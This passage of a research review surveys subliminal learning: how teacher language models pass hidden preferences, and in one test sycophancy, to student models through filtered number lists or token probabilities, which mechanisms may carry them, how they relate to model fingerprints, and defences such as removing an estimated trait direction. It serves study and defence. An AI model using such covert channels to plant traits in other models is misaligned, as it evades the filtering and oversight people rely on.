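They reasoned that noise should obscure meaningful links but create more accidental ones, which teacher and student would share. Across ten random seeds, the noise made the students' gains 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. The noise alone hardly changed which animals the models preferred.

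The result supports the idea that accidental links carry the trait, but noise might also make a student easier to influence, whatever the lists contain. A more direct test would give the teacher and student different noise. The gain should then disappear if the added links carry the trait, but remain if noise only makes the student easier to influence. Hadley and Gultepe mention such variants but ran only the version with shared noise.

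On their account, a model turns an instruction into numbers almost as arbitrarily as a random network would, so a student can recover the instruction from the numbers only if it has the same accidental links between the two. They infer that teacher and student must share an initialization. The transfer between Pythia and OLMo contradicts this requirement. A weaker version fits better, in which accidental links carry most of the trait between copies of one model and other links carry a little of it to different models.

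Hadley and Gultepe's experiments also conflict with the steering account. When they steered a teacher with a vector for cats, the student's internal state shifted in the same direction, most strongly at the layer where they had added the vector. When they gave the teacher an instruction instead, the student's shift had little similarity to that vector at any layer. This comparison alone is inconclusive, because they took their vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the instruction's effect on number prompts.

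A second test is harder to reconcile. Hadley and Gultepe froze the student and trained only one vector at one layer. This transferred the preference more strongly than LoRA did when the lists came from a steered teacher, but it failed when they came from an instructed teacher. *Subliminal Steering* reports a similar failure in preliminary tests. An instruction changes the model's state at every layer, and one vector at one layer may be too simple to reproduce that.

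The student's change also depends on context. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. With the best LoRA setting, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the same system prompt, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. Applying the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. So even if the student learns something like a steering vector, the vector seems tied to words the student saw during training. A test of an unrelated student could miss a trait if it used a different system prompt from the one in training.

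### Entangled tokens

A link between a number and an animal could also arise in the unembedding matrix, which contains one row of values for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row and the model's internal state. Pythia-410M scores about 50,000 tokens from a state of 1,024 values, so many of the rows must overlap.

Suppose the state has two numbers, the row for "owl" is (1, 0), and the row for "087" is (0.6, 0.8). Adding either row to the state raises the score of that row's token by 1 and the score of the other token by 0.6. A teacher that favours owls would therefore write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to favour owls.

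Amir Zur and colleagues proposed this mechanism in Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* and called it token entanglement. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind also worked for some of the animals for which a preference had transferred in the original number-list experiments, such as bears and penguins. Neither method worked for dogs or lions.

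This shows that a number can evoke an animal in Qwen, but not that number lists transmit traits in the same way. If training only raised the score of "cat", the student should also name the cat more often as its least favourite animal. Blank and colleagues report that it never does. Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested the proposal directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) and found that traits still transferred after they removed entangled numbers from the training data.

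Entanglement predicts transfer to an unrelated student only if the teacher and student happen to have similar overlaps between the same numbers and animals. Nothing about the meaning of "087" would lead two separately trained models to place it close to "owl".

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that random sampling gradually reveals the teacher's full probabilities, because traits still transferred when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. They trace the signal to what they call divergence tokens.

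Schrodi and colleagues find these tokens by taking a list from one teacher and checking which token teachers with other preferences would have predicted at each position. A cat-loving and an owl-loving teacher usually agree, because the prompt and the format leave little choice. Occasionally two digits are almost equally likely, and which one a teacher predicts depends on the animal it was instructed to love. Only about 5% to 18% of tokens differ between teachers in this way. When the researchers left these tokens out of the loss, the transfer largely disappeared.

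Divergence tokens show where in a list the evidence is, but not why it makes a student prefer owls. The idea fits both steering and accidental links, since either could decide a close choice between two digits. It gives no firm prediction for an unrelated student, which can learn that the teacher wrote a 6 instead of a 3 but may have no internal link between that choice and owls.

The importance of each choice's context varies between models. Tang and colleagues made synthetic lists that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% between copies of OLMo-1B. Overall frequencies reflect a teacher's consistent preference for certain numbers, but they lose most of the evidence if its preferred digit depends on the preceding numbers.

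### Related words in the vocabulary

Madl found that one kind of entanglement, among tokens with related meanings, does carry over between models. The main teacher was Pythia-410M, fine-tuned to give one token, such as "seven" or "owl", a high probability. The student trained on the teacher's full probabilities on sequences of random tokens, but the loss left out the chosen token. Even so, the student's average probability for that token on neutral prompts rose from about 0.00007 to 0.51. In a small Qwen model it rose to 0.62.

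When the hidden token was "seven", the other tokens that gained most were words such as "eight", "nine" and "six". For "owl", they included "eagle". The rows for such words point in similar directions, so learning to favour the neighbours also raises the hidden token. Madl confirmed this in Pythia by changing either the student's unembedding matrix or the loss:

| Change | Student's probability for the hidden token |
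|---|---|
| None | About 0.5 |
| Remove the overlap between its row and its neighbours' rows | Below 0.001 |
| Remove its overlap with equally many random directions | About 0.5 |
| Leave its 5 nearest neighbours out of the loss | 0.33 |
| Leave its 20 nearest neighbours out of the loss | 0.21 |
| Leave its 100 nearest neighbours out of the loss | 0.03 |
| Leave out 100 other tokens of similar frequency | 0.49 |

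Raising the neighbours' probabilities was enough even without a teacher that had the trait. Madl took an ordinary model's probabilities, shifted some of the total towards the hidden token's neighbours, and trained a student on the result. The student's probability for the hidden token rose to as much as 0.13.

Students built on other base models acquired the trait just as strongly. Madl first used a version of Pythia-410M pretrained on text without duplicates. Students built on it acquired the trait at least as well as students built on the teacher's own base model in all eight settings tested. Madl describes this version as having the same seed, so it may have started from the same random weights. A second test is more informative because it used RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a larger model from a separate pretraining run, with a different architecture but the same tokenizer. Over twelve traits,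 students built on this model gave the hidden token an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. Students built on RWKV-4, a recurrent network that doesn't use attention, also acquired the trait.

Transfer can be this strong because separately trained models place the same words close together. Madl compared tokens' 40 nearest neighbours in the two versions of Pythia. For a typical token, about 32 of the 40 were the same, and the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists was 0.66. A comparison with RedPajama gave a ratio of 0.68.

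The steering and vocabulary accounts overlap. In Madl's student, a single direction in the internal state explained 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose. An unrelated student can therefore learn its own direction with the same effect on words, even if none of its layers correspond to the teacher's.

This signal is hidden in the sense that the loss never includes "owl", but anyone who read the teacher's probabilities would notice that "eagle" and other related words were unusually likely. The result shows that leaving a word out of the loss does not remove the preference for what it names. It is weaker evidence that a pattern meaningless to readers can cross between architectures.

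Not every trait spreads this way. Madl also trained students on a sycophantic teacher's responses to factual claims, leaving words such as "yes", "no" and "right" out of the loss. The students still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. Also leaving out the neighbours of those words lowered this only to 59%. When Madl combined the trained student's layers with the original model's unembedding matrix, the whole effect remained. The original layers combined with the student's unembedding matrix showed almost none of it.

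So a behaviour that depends on judging a claim seems to lie in the network's internal computation, where separately trained models may have less in common. These prompts still contained claims to agree or disagree with, so the test does not show that sycophancy can pass through unrelated text, or how well such a behaviour would reach a student with a different base model.

### Removing animal names from the loss

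A test by Tang and colleagues shows how much of the transfer between models depends on related words. Their student models learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text, and the loss at each position included only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. A teacher that preferred bears had bear-related words in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, although such words were still rare.

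The researchers then removed ten animal names from the calculation, 43 tokens including plurals, capitalized forms and versions with leading spaces. They did this before converting the scores into probabilities, so the loss no longer depended directly on the student's scores for those names. When teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control. When the student was instead the larger Pythia-410M, almost no transfer remained.

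This is consistent with Madl's results. Madl hid one token but kept its neighbours, and the trait still passed to other models undiminished. Tang and colleagues removed the animal and nine others, which were probably among its closest neighbours. Most of what had reached the larger model therefore came from animal names.

The transfer that remained between copies of Pythia-160M could come from a signal specific to that model or, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, from related words that were not on the list, such as "fur" or "paw". But such words should have increased transfer to the larger model too, so the difference between the two students suggests that at least part of the remaining transfer was specific to Pythia-160M.

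### Sampled text and full probabilities

The disagreements become smaller once one separates experiments by what the student sees. With the soft-label loss, training pushes the score of "owl" at each position by

q(owl) − p(owl)

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. If the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.0001, the push is upwards by 0.0009, even in the middle of a number list.

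With sampled text, the push is 1 − p(owl) when the next token is "owl" and −p(owl) otherwise. Over unlimited samples, the average would be the same as with full probabilities. But the filter discards every list that contains a word, so "owl" never appears and the push is always slightly downwards. The matched control receives almost the same downward push, so any difference between the two students must come from the numbers.

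| Experiment | What the student trains on | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Sampled number lists | None detected |
| Tang and colleagues | Sampled number lists | Weak, and clear in only a minority of students |
| Tang and colleagues | Full probabilities on ordinary text | Clear in 26 of 30 pairs |
| Tang and colleagues | Top ten probabilities without animal names | Almost none in the pair described above |
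| Madl | Full probabilities without the trait's own token | As strong as within one base model |

Full probabilities are not essential. Madl repeated the experiment on random-token sequences using only the teacher's most probable token at each position, again leaving out the hidden token. Between models with the same base, the student's probability for the hidden token was still 0.51, compared with 0.55 for full probabilities. The chosen tokens could still include related words. This route depends on such words being in the training signal, and filtered number lists contain none that relate to an animal.

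A preference for one digit is an exception, because a digit's neighbours are mostly other numbers. Madl trained students on number lists from a teacher with a favourite digit, and left that digit out of the loss. The digit's probability still rose about 110-fold, but only to 0.017. Removing the overlap with neighbouring rows eliminated the effect, so the vocabulary route can work in number lists, though weakly.

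None of these mechanisms fully explains how number lists carried a preference for dogs between Pythia and OLMo. Both models were trained on large web datasets and have similar tokenizers, so they may share faint associations between numbers and animals. If those associations lie in the vocabulary, removing the overlap between the student's row for "dog" and its rows for numbers should stop the transfer. If the transfer continues, the link probably lies deeper in the network.

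### Are LoRA and adaptive optimizers necessary?

Two claims about training methods would, if true, limit every mechanism above: that hidden traits transfer only under LoRA, and that they need an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a few weights with very large gradients can't dominate the update. The theorem about shared starting weights covers only plain gradient steps, so it doesn't settle the question.

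Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. They varied its rank, which sets how many independent directions the added matrices can use. Transfer usually rose with rank and then fell again. For cats in Qwen2.5-7B, the student's rate was 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced no transfer. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo.

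These two groups disagree about optimizers. Blank and colleagues found that SGD failed in Qwen even when it reached about the same training loss as Adam. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as a version of Adam in the same model. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result with Nief's settings.

One of Blank and colleagues' experiments suggests a way to reconcile the results. They froze the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step size. The trait then transferred without Adam. So the student needs some way to stop a few weights from overwhelming a weak signal, but it doesn't need a separately adapted step for every weight.

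Later experiments show that neither requirement holds in general. With steered teachers, *Subliminal Steering* found transfer in four models under full fine-tuning with Adam, and also under LoRA with plain SGD. For Qwen, SGD needed a learning rate of 0.3, 1,500 times the rate used with Adam, so an experimenter who kept the usual rate would have seen no transfer. However, steering produces a stronger signal than an instruction does, so these results alone could not show that transfer would occur with ordinary teachers.

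Tang and colleagues dropped LoRA and Adam at the same time, and Pythia-160M still acquired a preference from the number lists of a fine-tuned teacher. *Subliminal Steering* also cites work in which tuning the learning rate and the amount of data for each setup produced transfer at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. LoRA and Adam therefore make hidden traits easier to transfer with common settings, but neither is necessary.

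Other training details can matter just as much. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer between copies of Llama-3.1-8B, but in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments with the same model, students of instructed teachers named the target animal almost every time. Both groups used LoRA and a version of Adam, but Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists and Nief and colleagues on 10,000. The failed tests between Qwen and OLMo also used a standard set of 10,000. If a change in settings can decide whether a trait passes between copies of Llama, failure under one standard configuration is weak evidence that traits can't pass between models of different architectures.

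## Is the part that identifies the model also the part that carries the trait?

The part that identifies the model probably overlaps only slightly with the part that carries the trait. A single answer is often enough to show which model wrote it, whereas a trait may change a model's text so slightly that only a large collection of answers would reveal it. Some changes to the training data also weaken trait transfer without making the source harder to identify. However, both signals can lie in simple frequencies of words or numbers, and the main studies have measured them separately.

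### How much text each signal needs

Let P_A(x) be the probability that model A writes the text x in reply to a given prompt, and P_B(x) the probability that model B does. Let P_At(x) be A's probability when it has the trait. For that text, the two signals are

identity signal = log P_A(x) − log P_B(x)

trait signal = log P_At(x) − log P_A(x)

A positive identity signal is evidence that A, rather than B, wrote the text. A positive trait signal is evidence that A had the trait when it wrote the text. The average identity signal over A's texts is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and so is the average trait signal over the texts that A writes with the trait. With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so three nats turn even odds into about 20 to 1.

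Suppose that a certain word makes up 2% of A's text, 1% of B's, and 2.05% of A's when A has the trait. If the models differ in nothing else, each word of A's text provides on average this much evidence against B:

0.02 × log(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039 nats

The same calculation for the trait gives a far smaller number:

| Question | Rates compared | Evidence per word | Words needed for three nats |
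|---|---|---|---|
| Did A or B write this? | 2% and 1% | 0.0039 nats | About 770 |
| Did A have the trait? | 2.05% and 2% | 0.0000063 nats | About 470,000 |

The trait changes the word's rate by a twentieth of the difference between the models, but the evidence is about 600 times weaker, because evidence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. One long answer could identify the model, while detecting the trait would take as much text as several novels. Real models differ in many words at once, so both tasks take less text than this.

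Published results suggest a similar gap. The classifier built by Sun and colleagues distinguished ChatGPT's answers from Claude's 99.3% of the time. If its scores for the two models follow bell curves of equal width, each answer provides about 12 nats of evidence. On the same assumption, the AUC of 0.53 that van der Weijden and colleagues found for a panda-loving teacher's number lists corresponds to about 0.006 nats per list. About 500 lists would then provide three nats, and the 10,000 lists in a student's training data would provide nearly 60. These estimates are rough, since an AUC so close to 0.5 may partly reflect chance and a better classifier might find more evidence in each list. Number lists also leave a model fewer choices than prose does, so the type of text explains some of the gap.

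A weak trait signal could still lie in the same features as the fingerprint, as in the example, where one word carries both. Even then, removing the fingerprint doesn't necessarily remove the trait. Suppose an editor cuts every second use of the word from A's texts. The word's rate falls to about 1% if A lacks the trait, the same as B's rate, and to about 1.03% if A has it. The word no longer distinguishes A from B, but someone with about twice as much text as before could still detect the trait.

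### A small signal that stays the same

A trait may be easier to find by comparing several collections of text from the same teacher. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have a teacher write datasets for different tasks, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The changes in each copy's weights reflect both its task and the teacher's trait. The researchers assume that the trait contributes a small change that is nearly the same for every task, while useful skills contribute large changes that vary from task to task.

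Suppose the changes along the trait's direction average 1 with a variance of 0.01, and those along a skill's direction average 5 with a variance of 4. The skill dominates the average change. But dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and only 1.25 for the skill. Egan and colleagues' full method also corrects for correlations between directions:

estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average weight change

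where S is the covariance matrix of the weight changes across datasets. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered hidden animal preferences without any information about which animal to look for. Removing the estimated direction suppressed the preference and hardly affected performance on the tasks.

This method works best when teacher and student share a base model, because the teacher then has no fingerprint relative to the student. A student from another family would also learn the teacher's general habits from every dataset. Those habits would be as consistent as the trait and probably larger, so the method might return the fingerprint instead of the trait. Egan and colleagues note that the method always returns some direction, whether or not it is a trait.

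### Conspicuous numbers and hidden preferences

The most noticeable patterns in a teacher's number lists may be unrelated to its trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues counted how often each number appeared in 30,000 lists that Qwen2.5-7B wrote when told to love pandas. Some numbers were much more common than others, especially those with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678. Almost exactly the same numbers stood out in the lists Qwen wrote without the instruction. These patterns might help identify Qwen, but they can't explain why a student comes to prefer pandas.

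Van der Weijden and colleagues also varied how many digits the numbers could have. The students' preferences generally grew stronger as the numbers went from three digits to two to one. The researchers had expected the opposite, since shorter numbers would give the teacher less room to express a hidden preference. They suggest that a smaller range concentrates the signal in fewer tokens. Models are usually harder to tell apart when a task leaves them few choices, so transfer may have become stronger here while the fingerprint became weaker. The researchers did not test whether a classifier could identify the source of the lists.

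### Keeping only the frequencies

The clearest evidence that fingerprints and traits can lie in the same kind of pattern comes from an experiment by Tang and colleagues. They tested whether a teacher's number frequencies are enough to pass on its preference:

1. Take the first number from each of the biased teacher's 10,000 lists, and count how often each number occurs.
2. Take lists that the unbiased base model wrote, and keep their prompts, length and formatting.
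3. Replace every number in these lists with an independent random draw from the teacher's frequencies.
4. Train a student on the result, and compare its gain over the control with the gain from the teacher's real lists.

The synthetic lists contain no information about how the teacher's numbers depended on the prompt or on one another. The table shows how much of the transfer remained, with a column for each of three versions of Pythia-160M. The teacher and student had the same base model in every case.

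| Preference | Original model | Same initialization, different data order | Different initialization and data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 62% | 92% | 46% |
| Cat | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Lion | 52% | 40% | 72% |
| Pig | 69% | 91% | 47% |

The error ranges are wide, for example 42% to 82% for dogs in the original model, but none includes zero. In four OLMo-1B models, a preference for elephants kept only 5%, 27%, 28% and 36% of its transfer.

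Word frequencies also account for much of a model's fingerprint, but the frequency shifts that identify a model are not necessarily the ones that carry its trait.

Whether the preference transfers usually depends on which numbers are common, not just on how uneven the frequencies are. In six further tests, Tang and colleagues kept the teacher's frequencies but reassigned them at random among numbers of the same length, so that 417 might get the frequency of 682. The lists were just as uneven as before, but in five of the six tests the transfer fell almost to the level of the control.

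The percentages in the table probably overstate how much of the original signal lies in frequencies. The teachers' real lists contained 1.0 to 1.2 numbers on average, while the synthetic lists contained about ten, so students trained on the synthetic lists saw many more draws from the teacher's frequencies. With one number per synthetic list, the dog preference in the original model kept 29% of its transfer instead of 62%.

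The share that survives also depends on the teacher. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with teachers and students from eight points in Pythia's pretraining. The synthetic lists kept between 28% and 129% of the transfer, averaged over students, depending on the teacher's checkpoint. Values above 100% may be due to the extra numbers. Changing the student's checkpoint made much less difference from step 95,000 onwards, with averages between 76% and 92%. So how far a preference shows up in simple frequencies seems to depend mainly on the teacher's text.

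All these tests used teachers and students from the same pretraining run, so they don't show that frequencies carried the weak preferences that passed between Pythia and OLMo. Training OLMo students on synthetic lists from Pythia teachers would test this directly.

### Shuffling the numbers

Tests on larger models suggest that frequencies alone carry little of the trait. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers, breaking each one's connection to the prompt and to its neighbours, and this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Gemma. Shuffled lists keep more information than Tang and colleagues' synthetic lists, which use only the frequencies of the first numbers, so lost information alone can't explain why more of the transfer survived in Pythia.

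List length may be part of the explanation. When a Pythia teacher writes a single number, there is no order to destroy, only a connection between that number and the prompt. But the strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number per list, and much less of their transfer survived. Their choice of number probably depends more on the prompt than the Pythia teachers' choice does.

Another possible reason is that the teachers acquired their preferences in different ways. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their Pythia teachers, which can change number frequencies considerably. Across eleven versions of the model, transfer was stronger when the teacher's first numbers were concentrated on fewer values (rank correlation 0.77). By contrast, instructing Qwen to love pandas hardly changed its overall number frequencies. Such a teacher would have to pass on its preference mostly through number choices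 that depend on context, and shuffling destroys that dependence.

Sun and colleagues could still identify most chat models' answers after shuffling the words, so identification depends much less on order than trait transfer does. The comparison is imperfect because they shuffled words only within each answer and worked with prose. Still, it suggests that in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, much of the trait signal lies in patterns that a classifier doesn't need to identify the source.

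### Rewriting the prompt or the answer

Paraphrasing seems at first to give the same contrast. After another model has paraphrased a set of answers, a retrained classifier can usually still identify the model that originally wrote them, but Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing suppresses trait transfer. Hadley and Gultepe cite this finding as evidence that small changes to a dataset destroy the hidden signal.

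But Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, according to Gisler and colleagues and to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The student was trained on the teacher's answers, paired with reworded prompts. Since a classifier would examine the answers, which did not change, it matters little which model did the paraphrasing.

Suppose a teacher answers "Continue this sequence" with five numbers, and the student trains on the same five numbers as a response to "Add more numbers to this list". A classifier that reads only the answers would be as accurate as before. If transfer falls, some of the trait signal must depend on the match between the prompt and the answer. This would fit the dependence on the system prompt that Nief and colleagues found.

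Changing the prompt doesn't reliably prevent transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested this on written solutions to mathematics problems, using five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They had GPT-5 write 5,184 versions of the standard instructions that followed each problem, and replaced the originals with random picks from this set. In many combinations of model and animal, the student still acquired the teacher's preference for the animal. This was a milder change than rewording the whole prompt, because the problems stayed the same.

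A fair comparison with the identification tests would require a different, unbiased model to rewrite the teacher's answers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a trait survived such rewriting, usually in weaker form, and reached students from other model families, but it did not measure whether the teacher could still be identified from the rewritten text. In prose, the surviving signal could also be a faint hint in the content rather than a statistical fingerprint. Number lists avoid this problem, but they can't be paraphrased.

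### Weighing the three possible answers

Most of a fingerprint seems only to identify the model that wrote the text. Qwen produces 123 unusually often with or without the trait, and changing the prompt can weaken transfer even when the answers stay the same. But this isn't a general rule, because in Pythia the frequencies of numbers were enough to pass on a preference.

Dividing the trait signal into a common part and a model-specific part helps us judge whether traits pass only between related models. Suppose a love of owls raises the log-probability of a certain number by 0.10 in model A and by 0.02 in model B. The common part is the average, 0.06, and the specific parts are +0.04 for A and −0.04 for B. The specific part is a kind of fingerprint, because someone who knew how a love of owls changes each model's numbers could use the change to identify the model. A student built on A can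 use both parts of A's signal, while a student built on B can use mainly the common part.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* similarly describes a trait's effects as partly shared between models and partly specific to one. If the specific part is large and the shared part small, that would explain why number lists usually carry traits strongly between copies of one model but only weakly between different models. The transfer between Pythia and OLMo does not fit the strict claim that students unrelated to the teacher acquire nothing.

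Hadley and Gultepe's account of accidental links makes a common part unlikely. It implies that even similar instructions, such as loving lions and loving tigers, need not produce similar lists. However, Zhao and Zhong compared 30 favourite colours in Qwen2.5-7B and found that transfer between two colours tended to be stronger when their teachers wrote more similar text. The mapping from traits to text therefore seems to have some structure within one model, though other models need not share it.

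The view that fingerprints carry traits to any student is the hardest to assess. Transfer between unrelated models shows that their texts contain some signal both can use, but not that this signal helps identify the teacher.

### An experiment that would measure both signals

A direct test would vary the teacher's base model, the trait and the student's base model independently, remove the identity signal from the text, and measure both identification and transfer. Number lists are the most practical choice:

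1. Choose three base models whose lists pass traits to copies of themselves. For each one, make three teachers with different traits and one without a trait, or 12 teachers in all.
2. Have each teacher write number lists, and prepare a second version of each dataset without the identity signal. This gives 24 datasets.
3. Train new classifiers to name the base model behind each version, both from single lists and from large batches.
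4. Train a student from each of the three base models on every dataset, which makes 72 students before any repeats.
5. Test every student for all three traits, and subtract the result for a matched control trained on the same version of the trait-free teacher's lists.

The difficult step is removing the identity signal without damaging the trait signal. Researchers could do this by giving each list x from model A a weight:

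w(x) = P_ref(x) / P_A(x)

Here P_ref is a common reference, such as the average of the three base models' probabilities. They would then select lists for training in proportion to their weights. After this step, the trait-free lists from all three models follow the same distribution, P_ref. Lists from A with the trait follow P_ref(x) × P_At(x) / P_A(x), apart from a constant factor, so they keep the ratio that defines the trait signal.

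A classifier should then be unable to identify the source of the trait-free lists. If it can still identify the source of lists with the trait, its remaining accuracy reflects the model-specific part of the trait signal. The method would be impractical for prose. If a single answer provides 12 nats of evidence about its author, typical weights differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and a few answers would dominate the dataset.

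The weighting would affect related and unrelated students differently. For a student built on the teacher's own base model, the original lists have no fingerprint to learn, and the weighting makes them less familiar. For an unrelated student, it usually removes some of the difference between the teacher's habits and its own. The possible results would have different explanations:

| Effect of the weighting on transfer | Likely explanation |
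|---|---|
| Little change in any student | Students can learn the trait without the fingerprint |
| Weaker in related students, stronger in unrelated ones | A mismatch in general habits interferes with learning the trait |
| Weaker in all students | The trait signal works best together with the teacher's usual patterns |

Testing students only at the end of training could miss some of these effects. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a student's preference for an animal can rise sharply and then fall. Preferences also drifted in students whose teachers had no trait, especially preferences that were already fairly common before training (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). The comparison with a control should therefore cover several points in training.

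Several studies cover parts of this design. Tang and colleagues varied the base models of both teachers and students, and Zhao and Zhong varied the trait systematically. The studies that traced students to their teachers measured identification across model families but did not give the teachers hidden traits. The Pythia and OLMo models would be a good starting point for a combined experiment, because their weights are public and transfer between them is already measurable.

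## What does this imply for models pretrained on web text written by other models?

A new model pretrained on today's web will probably pick up some of the style of other models, and it can acquire dispositions that the text openly describes. Whether it also acquires hidden traits is unknown. In the experiments on hidden traits, already pretrained students learned from one teacher at a time, whereas the web mixes text from many models with a larger amount of human writing.

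### How much of the web do models write?

The most thorough measurement is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of the public web is a main source of pretraining text. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. This share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

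Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. If a detector catches a fraction s of model-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, then

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues' main detector caught about 72.5% of model-written English text (s) and wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English text (f). If it flagged 27% of English pages, the true share would be (27 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. Their full model makes this correction separately for many groups of pages and combines two detectors for English. They measured f on snapshots from before 2022, assuming that models had written almost none of those pages. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from that period, which supports the assumption. The estimates for other languages are less reliable because the main detector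 caught only 36.3% of the model-written texts in a multilingual benchmark, and those texts came from 2023 models.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center ran the same detector on English pages from the same archive for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They found signs of a model's work in 10% of pages from July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 13%, assuming an f of 1% and the same s. Pew's threshold also seems stricter, since it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These differences may explain much of the gap, but the share for English pages remains uncertain by a factor of up to three.

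The model-written share is higher among new pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The marketing firm Graphite analysed 65,000 web addresses from 2020 to 2025 and found that models and people had written roughly equal numbers of new articles since late 2024, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that a repeat analysis in early 2026, using three detectors, found a model-written share of 50%.

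| Who counted | What they counted | Share written or edited by models |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| | English-only pages | 32.8% |
| | Pages with no English | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The Pew Research Center explains in its notes on method that the 35% comes from a small and unrepresentative group of pages, since only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date. Graphite counted an article as written by a model only if a model wrote more than half of it.

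These figures don't measure the share of model-written text in a training corpus, because developers count tokens instead of pages, combine new snapshots with old ones, and filter heavily. The share also depends on which sites a corpus includes. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages but about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. Among the few hundred sites with the most important incoming links, the share was 11.6%, compared with 27.5% for the least connected sites. A corpus that favours well-known sites would therefore contain less model-written text than the web as a whole.

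### Dilution by other text

Mixing a teacher's text with other text weakens the transfer of hidden traits. Hu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the 10,000 number lists written by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher that had a favourite animal with unbiased numbers. The student's preference for the animal rose with the share of the teacher's lists they kept. Because the total stayed at 10,000, a smaller share also meant fewer of the teacher's lists, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The distinction matters for web text, where a small share can still be an enormous amount.

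As a rough calculation, suppose models write 24% of a corpus, and one model with a hidden trait writes a tenth of that (2.4% of the whole). If nothing distinguished its pages from the others, the trait would shift the corpus's overall statistics by only 2.4% as much as it shifts the model's own text. Evidence grows with the square of a small shift, so detecting the trait would take about 1,700 times as much text. If 10,000 texts are enough to detect it in the model's own output, detecting it in the mixed corpus would take about 17 million, which is only about 1% of the usable pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot.

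More text makes the shift easier to detect but doesn't enlarge it. A student that matched the corpus perfectly would learn only 2.4% of the original shift.

The fingerprint could change this result if it lets the student distinguish the model's pages from human writing, because the student could then learn the statistics of each separately. Next-token training encourages this, since a page's source helps predict its next word. The student would then need only about 42 times as much text and would learn the shift at full strength, though perhaps only for text in that model's style. Later fine-tuning on answers in a similar style might make the trait appear. No experiment has tested this for hidden traits.

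### Many teachers and far more data

When many models have written the web text, traits that differ between them should partly cancel, while traits they share should remain. If 25 models contribute equally and shift the text in unrelated directions, their average shift is typically a fifth of one model's, but it is as large as one model's if they all shift the text in the same direction. Web text is therefore more likely to pass on tendencies common to most assistants than the peculiarities of one.

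*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) gives a single teacher an instruction to love both an animal and a plant, to test whether both preferences can reach the student or whether they compete. Mixing text from teachers with different base models would imitate the web more closely.

The large amount of data used in web pretraining favours transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) considers two reasons why transfer through number lists takes so many lists. A small set might not cover enough situations to reveal the trait, or it might cover enough but give only a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, because each token is one random draw. The paper favours the second explanation, and a result from Tang and colleagues fits it. When their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a few hundred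 different texts, each used several times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave. A web page contains only sampled tokens, so a student pretrained on the web can't avoid the noise this way, but it can average over far more text.

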